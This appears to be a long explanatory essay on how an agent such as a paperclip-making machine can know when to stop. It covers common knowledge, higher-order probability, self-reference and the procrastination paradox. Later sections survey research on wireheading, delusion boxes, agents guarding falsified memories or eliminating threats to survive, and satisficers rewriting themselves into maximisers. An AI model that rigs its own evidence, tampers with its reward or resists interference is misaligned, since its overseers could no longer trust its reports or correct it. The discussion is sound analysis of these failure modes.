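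General A sends a messenger to General B with the message "attack at dawn". Even if the message arrives, A doesn't know that it has, so B sends the messenger back with an acknowledgement. B then doesn't know whether the acknowledgement has arrived, so A has to acknowledge it.

| Messages delivered | What the latest delivery adds |
|---|---|
| 1 | B knows the plan |
| 2 | A knows that B knows the plan |
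| 3 | B knows that A knows that B knows the plan |
| 4 | A knows that B knows that A knows that B knows the plan |

Each delivery adds at most one level. Halpern and Moses prove that no number of deliveries is enough, even if every message gets through. Suppose the generals follow fixed rules under which neither ever attacks alone, and neither attacks if no messages arrive. Suppose they do attack after some number of deliveries, and take the smallest such number. Whoever sent the last of these messages attacks without knowing that it arrived. If it had been lost, he would have been in the same local state, so he would still have attacked. Since neither general attacks alone, the other would have attacked too, after one fewer delivery. This contradicts the choice of the smallest number, so the generals never attack.

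With two generals, unlike with one machine, each level of knowledge doesn't guarantee the next, because the generals have different local states. A can't tell whether no messages have arrived or one has. B can't tell one from two, and A can't tell two from three. These pairs form a chain from any number of deliveries back to none, like the chains in arguments from margins for error. What each general knows depends on only one link, but a claim is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on, only if it is true at every point in the chain.

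Halpern and Moses show that under any correct set of rules, the generals can attack only if it is common knowledge that they are attacking. They also show that if messages can always go missing, sending them can't give the generals any common knowledge they would otherwise lack. If both can see the same clock, it can still become common knowledge that it is five o'clock. Moses later derived the need for common knowledge from his own principle. If each general attacks only when the other does, A must know that B is attacking in order to attack. A's knowledge is then also a condition for B's attack, so B must know that A knows, and the principle applies again at every further level.

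The generals can't attain common knowledge because neither can have it before the other does, and they have no way to make both of their local states change together. Fagin and colleagues reject the idea that the infinite number of levels in common knowledge is the obstacle. Even if each general has so few local states that a finite number of levels would be enough, the generals can't reach that number.

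### What the generals can do instead

Real armies and computer networks do coordinate, usually by settling for less than a guaranteed simultaneous attack. How much less depends on the messenger.

| How messages travel | What the generals can guarantee |
|---|---|
| They always arrive within a known time limit, and the generals share a clock | They attack at the same moment |
| They always arrive within a known time limit, but there is no shared clock | They attack within that limit of each other |
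| They always arrive eventually, with no time limit | If one attacks, the other eventually does |
| They may never arrive | Neither attacks alone, but only because neither ever attacks |

With a shared clock, A can write the time of sending on the message. If messages never take more than an hour, it is common knowledge an hour later that the message has arrived, and both generals can attack then. Without a clock, A can attack immediately after sending the message, and B can attack when it arrives. Fagin and colleagues show that the generals then don't gain common knowledge that A sent the message. A has to wait for the full time limit to know that B has received it, and just as long again for each further round of "A knows that B knows". Common knowledge requires infinitely many rounds, which would take forever even if the limit were a nanosecond. In practice, though, attacks a nanosecond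 apart would be close enough.

When messages may never arrive, relaxing the timing doesn't help. Halpern and Moses prove that the generals can't even guarantee that if one attacks, the other eventually will. The generals can, however, make it very likely that both will attack if each message has a good chance of arriving.

Tasks that only have to happen in a certain order require less knowledge. Suppose A may act only if some lasting condition is true, and B may act only after A has. Moses proves that B must then know that A knows the condition is true, as long as each remembers having acted. A third agent who must wait for B must know that B knows that A knows it. Each agent in the line adds one level of knowledge, so a finite line requires only finitely many levels.

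### A machine in two parts

The paperclip machine would face the generals' problem if its makers split it into a worker that bends the wire and a checker that inspects the tray, connected by a channel that sometimes loses messages. To keep the sensor problem separate, we can assume the checker can always tell when there are 32 good paperclips. What the two parts need to know then depends on how their makers want them to stop.

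Suppose the only requirement is that the worker not stop before there are 32 good paperclips. The checker sends "done" once it knows G, and can send it again if the message is lost. When the worker receives "done", it knows that the checker knows G, so it also knows G and can stop. The worker's knowledge depends on the checker's rule as well as on the message. If the checker sometimes sent "done" early to save time, the worker would not know G after receiving it.

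Suppose the checker must also stay on until the worker has stopped. It then has to know that the worker knows G, so the worker must send an acknowledgement. If the worker sends only one and it is lost, the checker will stay on forever. The makers can reduce this risk by having the worker stop bending wire but continue to answer messages. Two levels of knowledge are enough to keep the checker from switching off too soon, but no number of levels would guarantee that the acknowledgement arrives.

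But if neither part may stop unless the other stops at the same moment, the two parts are in the generals' position. If neither would stop in the absence of messages, neither will ever stop, even if every message happens to arrive. The same is true if the rule allows a delay and requires only that if one part stops, the other eventually does. The levels of knowledge, which coincided when the machine was whole, now form a vicious regress, because each part has to wait for an assurance that itself needs another.

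The makers could again settle for a high probability of the two parts stopping together. Zamir and Moses discuss an example in which two agents try to fire at the same time. The same method works for a checker and a worker that try to stop together. Each message has a one-in-ten chance of going missing. When the batch is good, the checker sends "done" twice in the first round and stops in the third. If at least one copy arrives, the worker replies "yes" in the second round and stops in the third. Otherwise it replies "no" and keeps working. Both copies go missing once in 100 times, so the two parts stop together 99% of the time.

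| Reply that reaches the checker | Probability | Checker's credence that the worker will stop |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.891 | 1 |
| None | 0.1 | 0.99 |
| "No" | 0.009 | 0 |

The checker's average credence is 0.891 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.99 + 0.009 × 0 = 0.99, as the theorem requires. Under these rules the checker stops even after a "no", when it is certain that the worker will not stop. If the makers have it keep running in that case, the probability that both parts stop, given that the checker does, rises to about 0.999. Sending more copies of "done" would also help. The worker would miss all of six copies only one time in a million, but no finite number would guarantee that it receives one.

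The makers could also remove the channel and have the worker and the checker share one memory. Halpern and Moses point out that if several processors share a memory, and what they know depends only on its contents, then whatever one of them knows is common knowledge among them all. If the worker and the checker both read "done" from the same memory cell, they have the same information and can stop together, as a single machine can. In practice they might read the cell a few nanoseconds apart. Fagin and colleagues argue that whether such a gap matters depends on what the system is for. Here, a gap of that size would not change the number of paperclips on the tray.

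## What if an agent is uncertain how certain it is?

A machine that halts when a stored credence reaches 0.99 doesn't need to assess how reliable that number is, but a more reflective agent might. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.99 to having made 32 good paperclips (G), but is only 99% sure that 0.99 is the right figure. It might seem that this second doubt should lower its credence in G, and that a doubt about the second doubt should lower it again. A probability assigned to a claim about a probability is called a higher-order probability, and philosophers have worried for almost three centuries that an endless series of them would leave nothing of the original one.

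### Hume's shrinking belief

David Hume gave the classic version of this worry in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). The rules of arithmetic are infallible, he argued, but people make mistakes in applying them. Someone who has just finished a long sum should therefore believe the answer only with some probability, which depends on how reliable they are and how hard the sum was. But their estimate of their own reliability could also be wrong. Hume thought this new doubt must weaken the original belief a little, a doubt about that doubt must weaken it a little more, and so on until no belief remained, because "no finite object can subsist under a decrease repeated *in infinitum*".

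Hume said he could find no error in this reasoning, but he did not conclude that people should believe nothing. Since people do have beliefs, he inferred that belief depends more on custom and feeling than on reason, and that human nature interrupts the doubts before they do much harm. On this view, people stop checking their sums because their nature makes them stop, much as the machine stops because of its halting condition.

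*The worst ever conceived by a man of genius* (Peijnenburg and Atkinson, 2020) takes its title from the philosopher David Stove's verdict on Hume's argument. Yet distinguished thinkers later raised similar objections, among them the statistician Leonard Savage, as Peijnenburg and Atkinson recount in *An Endless Hierarchy of Probabilities* (2011). If we allow probabilities of probabilities, an endless hierarchy seems to follow, and we can never determine the probability we started with. Hume's conclusion would leave the machine with no confidence in G at all, while Savage's would leave it with no definite credence to compare with 0.99.

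### Two things to be uncertain about

A reader of *A Little Puzzle about Termination* doubted that the machine had this problem. The reader wrote that it is sensible to build an agent that is fully certain of its own probabilities, and that it isn't clear how probabilities of probabilities are supposed to work. The answer depends on what the second probability is about.

An agent might be uncertain what its own credence is. According to its abstract on PhilArchive, Soshichi Uchii's *Higher order probabilities and coherence* (1973) proposes that an agent's higher-order credences are coherent only if it has credence *p* in a claim exactly when it is certain that its credence in the claim is *p*. By this standard, an agent that is 0.99 certain of being 0.99 certain is incoherent. A real machine with an unreliable memory could easily fail to meet the standard, but that would be a fault in the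 machine rather than a limit on all agents.

The second probability might instead be about what the agent's credence *should be*. In *Higher-Order Uncertainty*, Dorst (2018) gives that name to this kind of doubt and argues that it is common even among rational people. The machine can read 0.99 in its memory and still be uncertain whether its evidence supports 0.98. In *A Theory of Higher Order Probabilities*, Gaifman (2016) allows the "true" probability to be an objective one, an expert's, or the one the agent would reach with fuller knowledge. For the machine, these might be the real proportion of good batches, a quality inspector's estimate, and the figure it would get if it had time to finish its calculations.

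This second kind of uncertainty makes sense, and a single level of it is easy to handle. Suppose the machine thinks that its credence in G should be either 0.98 or 1.00, and gives each a probability of one half. Its credence in G is then

0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 1.00 = 0.99.

Suppose one process made 100 batches and got 98 right, and another made 100 and got them all right. The machine doesn't know which process made the batch it has, but 198 of the 200 are good, so it should be 99% confident that this one is good. That figure already accounts for its uncertainty about whether the right credence is 98% or 100%, so it has no reason to go below 99%.

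Another level of uncertainty needn't change the answer. The machine may be unsure whether 0.5 is the right probability for each process. If it thinks the right probability for the first is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.6, the average is still 0.5 and its credence in G is still 0.99.

Some doubts do lower the average. If the machine starts with a credence of 0.99 and then discovers a one-in-ten chance of a bug that would make 0.5 the right credence, its new credence should be 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.941. It should then keep testing, because it now has reason to think a bad batch is more likely. It would be wrong to stop at 0.99 and treat the bug as a separate problem about self-knowledge.

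Another reader of the post suggested that the machine should consider the whole spread of its possible credences. Its makers could require that only a small part of the spread lie below 0.99, rather than requiring an average of 0.99. The machine that is torn between 0.98 and 1.00 would fail this stricter goal, since half of its spread is at 0.98. But the stricter goal would not raise the machine's accuracy above its average credence, so makers who want good paperclips seem to have little reason to prefer it.

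The spread is more useful for deciding what to investigate. At a credence of 0.99, the machine's earlier test, which finds 90% of faults, adds 0.009 to the chance of success, so it isn't worth running if it carries a penalty of 0.01. If the machine could first find out which process made the batch, it would test only batches from the worse process, where the test adds 0.018 and is worth 0.008 after the penalty. Half the batches come from that process, so finding out is worth 0.004 on average. If finding out carries a larger penalty than that, the machine should stop without settling what its credence should be.

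### An endless chain of doubts

Hume's argument requires infinitely many doubts, all of which reduce confidence. Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2020) examine it in *Till at last there remain nothing* using the example of Maurice, a mathematician who adds the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 by hand and gets 500,500. Claim A is that this answer is right. Claim B is that A has at least some specified probability, claim C is that B does, and so on.

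Most of the philosophers who have analysed the argument mathematically, including Charles Sanders Peirce and W. V. Quine, treated it as repeated multiplication. If A has a probability of 0.9 given B, B has a probability of 0.9 given C, and so on, then Maurice's confidence falls from 0.9 to 0.81 to 0.729 and continues towards zero. Peirce and Quine objected that an infinite product of fractions can stay above zero if the fractions approach 1 fast enough. Atkinson and Peijnenburg agree, but they think the real mistake was to multiply the probabilities at all.

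Multiplying leaves out the possibility that A is true even though B is false. Maurice may be much worse at arithmetic than he thinks and still get 500,500, perhaps because two of his slips cancelled out. The omission is even more obvious for the machine. If it has overestimated how much its evidence supports G, the paperclips do not disappear from the tray. The correct formula, known as the rule of total probability, covers both cases:

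P(A) = P(A | B) × P(B) + P(A | not B) × P(not B)

Multiplication keeps the first half of the sum and drops the second.

Suppose that each claim in the machine's chain, starting with G, has a probability of 0.99 if the next claim is true and 0.5 if it is false. The rule then simplifies to

P(claim) = 0.5 + 0.49 × P(next claim).

To calculate P(G), we can provisionally treat a later claim in the chain as certain and work back to G, then repeat the calculation from a claim further along. The table compares the results with those from simply multiplying by 0.9 and with an example from Atkinson and Peijnenburg, in which the two probabilities are 0.9 and 0.5.

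| Number of links | Multiplying by 0.9 | Sum with 0.9 and 0.5 | Sum with 0.99 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.990 |
| 2 | 0.810 | 0.860 | 0.985 |
| 3 | 0.729 | 0.844 | 0.983 |
| 5 | 0.590 | 0.835 | 0.981 |
| 10 | 0.349 | 0.833 | 0.980 |
| Endless | 0 | 0.833 | 0.980 |

In an endless chain, every claim has the same infinite series of doubts ahead of it, so every claim has the same probability. If that probability is *x*, then *x* = 0.5 + 0.49*x*, which gives *x* = 0.5/0.51, or about 0.98.

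We can tell that P(G) can't be zero without doing the whole calculation. Whatever probability the second claim has, P(G) is an average of 0.99 and 0.5, so it must lie between them. The infinitely many doubts above the second claim can only move P(G) within that range.

The chain does contain an endless series of decreases, as Hume said. The first doubt lowers the machine's credence by 0.01, the second by 0.0049, and each later one by 0.49 times as much as the one before. Together they lower it by only about 0.0196. Atkinson and Peijnenburg conclude that the influence of successive doubts fades to nothing, and they suspect that Hume confused this with the fading of the belief itself.

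An endless series of doubts can still make a practical difference. In this example, it leaves the machine's credence at 0.5/0.51, or about 0.98, just below its threshold of 0.99. That credence is equivalent to odds of 50 to 1, and each clean count from the camera multiplies the odds by 99. If the doubts don't affect the reliability of the next count, one more clean count raises the odds to 4,950 to 1 and the credence to about 0.9998, which is above the threshold.

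Doubts can also raise a credence. In another of Atkinson and Peijnenburg's examples, each claim has a probability of 0.8 if the next is true and 0.3 if it is false, and Maurice gives the last claim he considers an even chance. His confidence in the sum is then 0.55 with one link, 0.575 with two, and 0.6 in the limit. Richard Price, a friend of Hume's, had made the bolder claim that doubting one's doubts should restore the original belief. Peijnenburg and Atkinson don't find his argument very successful, and the table shows why the claim isn't true in general.

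### How much the calculation proves

The result depends on the second probability being greater than zero. If each claim would certainly be false whenever the next one was, the sum would reduce to multiplication. With a fixed probability of 0.9 or 0.99 at each link, Hume would then be right that the probability shrinks towards zero. Some chains do work this way, such as a long line of messengers in which a message is lost if any one of them loses it. But the truth of a claim about paperclips doesn't depend in this way on the machine's opinion of its own judgement.

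Atkinson and Peijnenburg describe an exception. Distant doubts keep their influence when the conditional probabilities approach 1 so quickly that each claim practically follows from the next. This seems unlikely for an agent's doubts about itself, since the agent would have to treat each higher level of opinion about its own opinions as a better guide than the last.

The figures of 0.99 and 0.5 are judgements too, so they are open to the same doubts, and the calculation can't determine which figures the machine should use. But the figures needn't be exact or the same at every link. As long as the machine would keep some reasonable confidence in G even if its estimate turned out to be wrong, P(G) can't fall below that level, however many further doubts it has.

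Several Hume scholars reject this approach. David Owen and Don Garrett hold that Hume was describing how a belief loses its force and liveliness in the mind, which isn't a matter of calculation. Owen points out that a probability of zero for A would mean complete certainty that A is false, which a sceptic would not want to conclude. Kevin Meeker thinks the belief loses justification instead. These may be better readings of Hume, but whether a machine has met a threshold goal depends on a probability, and the rule of total probability is the right way to calculate it.

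Savage worried that the hierarchy leaves the first probability undetermined, but the chain in the table gives it a definite value. *A Consistent Set of Infinite-Order Probabilities* (Atkinson and Peijnenburg, 2013) shows that an infinite hierarchy of this kind is consistent by constructing a model of one with coin-making machines. It may still be hard to say what a claim at the fiftieth level means to anyone, but the agent doesn't have to. After ten links, its credence in G will lie between 0.9796 and 0.9804 whatever probability it gives the last claim.

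The same mathematics applies to an older problem about reasons. The machine may trust its count because of the camera, the camera because of a calibration record, the record because of the engineer who signed it, and so on. Atkinson and Peijnenburg prove in *Fading Foundations* (2017) that such a chain is formally equivalent to a hierarchy of probabilities about probabilities. The further a reason is from the original claim, the less it matters to that claim, so the machine can be confident in its count without tracing its reasons back to a first one.

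### A sentence about its own probability

Averaging works for doubts about cameras and calculations, but it doesn't guarantee that an agent can always know its own credences exactly. For some claims, no agent can know its credence exactly, even with perfect memory and unlimited time. One example is the sentence L, which says "My credence in L is below 0.99". Logicians have a standard method for building such sentences in any system that can express arithmetic and describe its own credences.

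Suppose the machine meets Uchii's standard and is always certain of its own credences.

1. If its credence in L is below 0.99, it is certain of this. But this is exactly what L says, so its credence in L must be 1, which is not below 0.99.
2. If its credence in L is 0.99 or more, it is certain of this too. It is then certain that L is false, so its credence in L must be 0, which is not 0.99 or more.

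Both possibilities lead to a contradiction, so an agent that can formulate L can't meet the standard.

Christiano, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2013), in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*, found a slightly weaker standard that an agent can meet. Their *reflection principle* requires that if the agent's credence in a claim lies strictly between two numbers *a* and *b*, the agent is certain that its credence lies strictly between them. They proved that some coherent way of assigning credences satisfies this principle for every claim, including claims like L.

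Under the reflection principle, the machine's credence in L has to be exactly 0.99, because any higher or lower figure leads back to the contradiction. The machine is certain that its credence is between 0.989 and 0.991, and equally certain of any narrower range around 0.99. But it can't tell whether its credence is exactly 0.99 or a tiny amount less. L is the claim that its credence is less than 0.99, so the machine is mistakenly 99% sure that it is less.

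Here the agent really has reached a threshold without knowing it. If its makers had told the machine to stop when its credence in L was at least 0.99, the machine would have met that condition while being 99% sure that it hadn't. A mechanism that could compare the credence with the threshold exactly would still stop the machine.

After one clean count, the machine's credence in G, the paperclip claim, is about 0.9989. This is strictly between 0.99 and 1, so by the reflection principle the machine is certain that it has passed its threshold. It is also certain that its credence in having passed the threshold is above 0.999999, or any other figure below 1, and the same holds at every higher level. Sentences like L prevent an agent from knowing all its credences perfectly, but the machine can still know almost everything it could want to know about G.

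However, no computer program could calculate the credences in this system. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a method that a computer can run in principle. It assigns credences to claims about mathematics and computer programs, and revises them day by day as it runs for longer. Its main requirement is that if the credences are treated as prices for bets, no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

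Such a trader could easily profit from an agent that systematically misjudged its own credences, so the requirement forces the agent to learn about itself. If its credence in a claim is inside some range by a clear margin, its credence that this is so approaches 1 as the days pass. If it considers a new version of L each day, about that day's credence, its credence in each day's version approaches 0.99. These guarantees apply only in the long run, with no indication of how soon the agent's knowledge of itself will become accurate.

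A designer who requires the machine to be completely certain of its credence may therefore be asking too much. If the designer instead requires it to be 0.999 certain that its credence is at least 0.99, this kind of agent will eventually reach that level, as long as the credence stays clearly above 0.99. The original threshold goal includes neither requirement.

### Knowing one's own program

Agents that deal in proof rather than probability face a stricter limit. *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (Alexander, 2019) describes such an agent as one that only lists theorems, forever. It is mechanical because a computer program could produce the whole list, and idealised because it never runs out of time and knows everything that follows from what it knows.

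Such an agent can't know both which program produces its list and that everything on the list is true. To see why, suppose it knows both, and let D be the sentence "My program never lists D". Because the agent knows its own program, it can treat D as an ordinary mathematical claim about that program. It can then reason as follows:

1. Everything my program lists is true, so if it lists D, then D is true.
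2. But if D is true, my program never lists D. So my program can't list D.
3. That is what D says, so D is true.

The agent has now proved D from things it knows, so D goes on its list. But this makes D false, and the agent was supposed to know only truths.

The agent can keep either piece of knowledge if it gives up the other. Timothy Carlson proved that it can know that it is truthful and that it has *some* program, as long as it doesn't know which. In *A machine that knows its own code*, Alexander (2018) constructed an agent that knows exactly which program it is but doesn't know that it is truthful. Its axioms include a description of the program that lists their consequences, and a theorem by Stephen Kleene guarantees that such a program exists. Alexander left out the axiom "whatever I know is true", although it is true of the agent.

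An agent can give up this axiom and keep every level of its knowledge. Alexander's agent satisfies the KK principle, so if we add G to what it knows, it has omega knowledge of G. It even knows that if it knows G then G is true, since this follows trivially from G.

The agent lacks the same assurance about claims that it doesn't know. If it knows that there are exactly 32 paperclips on the tray, it still can't know that its program will never list "there are 33". Knowing this would amount to knowing that its own reasoning is free of contradictions, and the logician Kurt Gödel proved that no consistent system of this kind can establish that about itself.

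The agent can therefore obey "stop when you know G", even if its makers also require it to know that it knows G, and so on at every level. If the rule were "stop when you know G and have proved that your reasoning contains no contradictions", the agent would run forever because it could never produce the proof, not because it had an endless series of possible conditions to meet.

The makers might hope to get round this by having a second machine check the first. In Alexander's 2019 paper, one agent *totally endorses* another if it knows the other's program and knows that the other is truthful. Alexander ranks agents using the ordinals, which continue the counting numbers past infinity, and proves that an agent ranks strictly above any agent it totally endorses. A strictly descending series of ordinals must end, so there can be no infinite series of agents in which each totally endorses the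 next.

A circle is impossible too, because going round it repeatedly would produce such a series. A worker and a checker therefore can't fully vouch for each other. The makers can put a checker above the worker and an inspector above the checker, but no other machine in the group will vouch for the one at the top. The worker can still stop, because it needs only an accurate message, not a complete account of why it should trust the sender.

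### Trusting a later self

An agent that plans ahead has to trust its own future reasoning, and this trust can keep it from acting. Fallenstein and Soares, in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, imagine an agent that wants a button to be pressed and doesn't care when. At each step it can press the button or do nothing. If it does nothing, it will face the same choice at the next step, running the same program. It reasons that it will then either press the button or find a good argument that the button will be pressed later. The button gets pressed in both cases, so it concludes that it can wait. It reasons the same way at every step and therefore never presses the button.

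Fallenstein and Soares call this the *procrastination paradox*. If the button is the machine's own off switch, the machine never stops, because it is too confident in its later self, which is just as confident in a still later one. This happens even though the machine has no doubts about whether its paperclips are finished or how certain it is.

In the formal version of the problem, the agent departs from a safe default action only if it can prove that the alternative is at least as good. To approve a later version of itself, it seems to need the assumption that everything the later version proves is true. But if both versions use the same proof system, that assumption makes the system inconsistent, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. By Löb's theorem, a related result, a system can prove "if this claim is provable in the system, it is true" only for claims that it can already prove.

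Without the assumption, the agent has the opposite problem and can't justify even obviously safe changes to itself. This is an advantage with the button, because an agent that can't prove that waiting is good enough falls back on its default action and presses the button now.

Replacing proofs with probabilities doesn't remove the difficulty. Fallenstein and Soares report that the system of Christiano and colleagues runs into the procrastination paradox in almost the same form. Its knowledge of its own credences is already as good as logic allows, so better self-knowledge apparently wouldn't solve the problem.

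One partial solution is to start the agent with a strong proof system that lets it trust a slightly weaker one, which lets it trust a weaker one still, and so on. An agent that starts seven systems above the bottom can approve seven successive versions of itself and no more. A more promising solution uses an infinite series of systems, each of which lets the agent trust the next, but only about claims of a certain form. These include claims that something holds at every moment, such as that the agent never destroys the world, provided that a computer could check each moment separately. They don't include the claim that a button will *eventually* be pressed, because no amount of waiting could show that to be false.

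The makers of the paperclip machine can avoid the paradox more simply. They can use a halting condition to switch the machine off, so that it never deliberates about when to stop and cannot put off stopping. If they want it to decide for itself, they can require it to press the switch by noon. It may still put this off all morning, but it can't do so at the last step before noon, because any later step would miss the deadline.

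## What happens when an agent's own certainty is part of what it wants?

A machine with a halting condition still chooses its actions for the sake of the paperclips, and its goals may give it no reason to stop when the condition stops it. Its makers could instead write the threshold into its *utility function*, the rule by which it scores outcomes. An outcome would score 1 if the machine's credence in G (the claim that there are 32 good paperclips) reached 0.99, and 0 otherwise. The machine would then choose its actions to bring its credence to at least 0.99.

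The two machines may behave alike at first, since counting paperclips is a natural way to become confident about their number. But a reader of *A Little Puzzle about Termination* warned that an agent which cares about its own state of mind may have a reason not to keep its beliefs accurate. How strong that reason is depends on how much the agent can achieve by honest testing.

### The limits of honest testing

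Suppose again that the machine has run out of wire and can't repair the batch, and that its credence in G is 0.9. The chance that its camera will report "32 good ones" is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.892, and this report would raise the credence to about 0.9989. The chance of a bad report is 0.108, and that report would lower the credence to about 0.083. The average of these two credences, weighted by their chances, is 0.9, the machine's starting credence.

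The same is true of any test. By its own lights, an agent's average credence after a test equals its credence before, because if it expected the test to make it more confident, it should be more confident already. This limits the machine's chance of ever getting from a credence of *c* to a higher credence of *p*:

1. Let the machine test until its credence reaches *p* or it has run *N* tests, whichever comes first. Let *q* be the chance that it reaches *p*.
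2. No test changes the average, so its average credence when it finishes is still *c*.
3. The cases in which it reaches *p* contribute at least *q* × *p* to that average, and the other cases can't contribute less than zero.
4. So *c* is at least *q* × *p*, which means that *q* is at most *c*/*p*.

This holds for any *N*, so it also holds for unlimited testing. The machine's chance of ever getting from 0.9 to 0.99 is at most 0.9/0.99, or about 0.909.

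A well-designed test can reach the limit exactly. Suppose that 990 out of 1,100 batches are good, and that a test passes every good batch and one bad batch in eleven. Then 1,000 batches pass, of which 990 are good, so a pass gives the machine a credence of 0.99. The camera does slightly worse. A single count has a 0.892 chance of getting the machine past 0.99, and unlimited counts raise this only to about 0.901, because a good batch always gets there eventually but a bad one has only one chance in 99. In the other tenth of cases, a machine with no wire would go on counting forever, even if its threshold were only a halting condition. If the machine could replace bad paperclips, the limit would no longer apply, because repairs change what is on the tray.

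Someone else may give the machine a different chance of reaching its threshold. *When several bayesians agree that there will be no reasoning to a foregone conclusion* (1996) gives conditions under which an investigator can't design an experiment that is certain to lower their credence in a hypothesis. It also considers an onlooker who agrees with the investigator about how the data arise but starts with a different credence. If an engineer is 99% sure that the batch is good, she will put the machine's chance of reaching its threshold at about 0.99, above the machine's limit of 0.909.

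The limit applies because the machine wants to be certain *that* the batch is good. If it only wanted to be certain *whether* the batch was good, enough independent counts would almost surely take its credence above 0.99 or below 0.01. But it could also become certain by snapping a paperclip in half, since it could then be sure the batch was bad.

### Rigging the evidence

The machine with no wire has, by its own estimate, at least a 9% chance of never reaching its threshold honestly. This gives it a reason to cheat if cheating would work.

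Cheating doesn't make an agent more certain if the agent takes the cheating into account. If the machine tapes a photograph of 32 perfect paperclips over the lens, the camera will report "32 good ones" whether G is true or false. The two probabilities in Bayes' rule are then equal, so the odds stay at 9 to 1. The photograph raises the number in the machine's memory only if the calculation leaves out what the machine has done, perhaps because a fixed routine multiplies the odds by 99 after every good report. The machine could also write 0.99 into its memory directly. This kind of tampering is called *wireheading*, after laboratory rats that neglected to eat because they could stimulate the pleasure centres of their brains through a wire.

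In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) use the rule about average credence to prevent some kinds of tampering. They point out that deciding to look in the fridge shouldn't by itself tell you whether there is milk in it. Holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes breaks this rule, because you can predict that the evidence will suggest there is milk.

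Everitt and Hutter's agents are uncertain about what their goal is. In one example, a chess-playing agent assigns probability 2/3 to the hypothesis that losing is worth −1, and 1/3 to the hypothesis that losing is worth +1. It can also settle for a neutral position, which is worth 0 under both hypotheses. If nothing prevents it, the agent loses on purpose and sets its reward sensor to report +1. Only the second hypothesis fits a lost game with a reward of +1, so the agent becomes certain that it was supposed to lose. Everitt and Hutter therefore allow only actions for which the agent's predictions about reward match its beliefs about what is valuable. This keeps its beliefs about its goal the same on average. The agent must then value losing at 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so it prefers the neutral position.

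Everitt and Hutter prove this result only for an agent that takes one action and receives one reward. The result removes the reason for deliberate tampering but does not rule out accidents. It would also be awkward to apply to the paperclip machine, because a rule against any action expected to raise the credence in G would forbid genuine repairs as well as the photograph. Everitt and Hutter avoid this problem because their agent cannot change what its goal really is, whereas the machine can change whether there are 32 good paperclips.

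### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) compares four kinds of agent that have complete control over their own inputs. Everything such an agent observes first passes through a *delusion box*, which runs a program the agent writes and can replace the input with something else.

| Agent | What it wants | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | A high reward, which arrives as part of each observation | Makes every observation contain the maximum reward |
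| Goal-seeking | Observations that count as reaching its goal, as soon as possible | Produces the shortest series of observations that counts |
| Prediction-seeking | To predict its next observation correctly | Produces a series that is easy to predict |
| Knowledge-seeking | To rule out as many possible environments as it can | Avoids relying on it, because invented observations reveal nothing about the world outside |

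The goal-seeking agent most resembles a machine that pursues a threshold. Its score for success halves with each step it takes. If reaching the goal honestly takes ten steps and faking it takes three, the agent will fake it if it believes the chance that the box exists is greater than 1 in 128. The reinforcement-learning agent may need to be more confident. If it expects an average reward of 0.5 without the box, Ring and Orseau's argument guarantees that it will use the box once it is more than two-thirds sure that the box exists.

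These results assume that the agents have unlimited computing power and have explored enough to be nearly sure a box exists. The first three agents also score only what they observe or how well they predict it, so they lose nothing by cutting themselves off from the world. Ring and Orseau offer arguments rather than full proofs. Their argument about the knowledge-seeking agent covers an ideal version that already knows its true environment, and they expect a version that is still learning to behave similarly.

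They recommend the knowledge-seeking agent as the only one of the four that behaves as designed. But it doesn't want to be certain of anything in particular. It learns most when its expectations are wrong, so it would probably stop checking a tray of paperclips after a few counts.

At first Ring and Orseau assume that nothing can harm an agent while it deludes itself. When they allow the environment to rewrite the agent's program, the reinforcement-learning agent behaves, under certain conditions, like an agent whose only aim is to survive. The goal-seeking agent might first look for somewhere safe to use the box, perhaps by hiding or eliminating threats. Similarly, if the paperclip machine has to *keep* its credence at 0.99 rather than just reach it once, it may have a reason to guard its falsified memory.

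### Scoring a model of the world

Hibbard (2012) replied in *Model-based Utility Functions* that an agent's utility should depend on its model of the world. The agent first infers a model from its past actions and observations, then uses the model to work out how well things are going. For example, Hibbard is content because he believes his dogs are resting in the kitchen, even though he can't see or hear them. He can also watch a film without mistaking it for reality, because he knows films are make-believe.

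The record has to include the agent's own actions. A machine that remembers taping a photograph over its lens can work out why all the reports are good, and won't take them as evidence of paperclips. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), which restates the proposal, therefore makes utility depend on the agent's entire history.

In one of Hibbard's examples, the environment contains something like a switch, which holds its position for four steps and then resets at random. The agent scores 1 whenever its latest guess matches the switch's position. By watching the switch, it can guess correctly on three of every four steps and half the time on the other, for an average score of 0.875. The agent doesn't falsify its own observations, because it would then lose track of the switch and average only 0.5.

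Hibbard acknowledges that two examples don't prove that all such agents avoid delusion. The designer also has to describe the goal before the agent learns its model, and the description may not match anything in that model. Once an agent has learned how a completely predictable environment works, it gains nothing by continuing to observe it. Similarly, if a paperclip machine's utility depends on the paperclips in its model and it has no wire, it has no reason to make a count, whether fake or honest.

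Hibbard's proposal works for the goal that 32 paperclips exist, but not for the goal that the machine's credence is at least 0.99. An accurate model of the world includes the machine's memory, so if the machine writes 0.99 there as its credence, the model will correctly show that the goal is met. Everitt and Hutter give a similar example of an agent whose utility depends on the state of the world but rewards it for whatever its sensor reports. They prove that an agent has no such reason to tamper if its utility depends only on the world outside its sensors. To get this protection, the makers would have to remove the 0.99 threshold from the machine's utility function.

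### Do satisficers want to become maximisers?

The makers could still use the threshold to decide when the machine has done enough, making it a *satisficer*, an agent that is satisfied once its expected utility reaches a set level. If 32 good paperclips score 1 and anything else scores 0, the machine's expected utility equals its credence in G, so it is satisfied once that credence reaches 0.99.

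Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argued that this kind of agent may not stay content with so little if it can rewrite itself. A maximiser always takes the action with the highest expected utility, while a satisficer sometimes settles for less. So, except where others punish maximisers for being maximisers,

expected utility with a maximiser in charge ≥ expected utility with a satisficer in charge.

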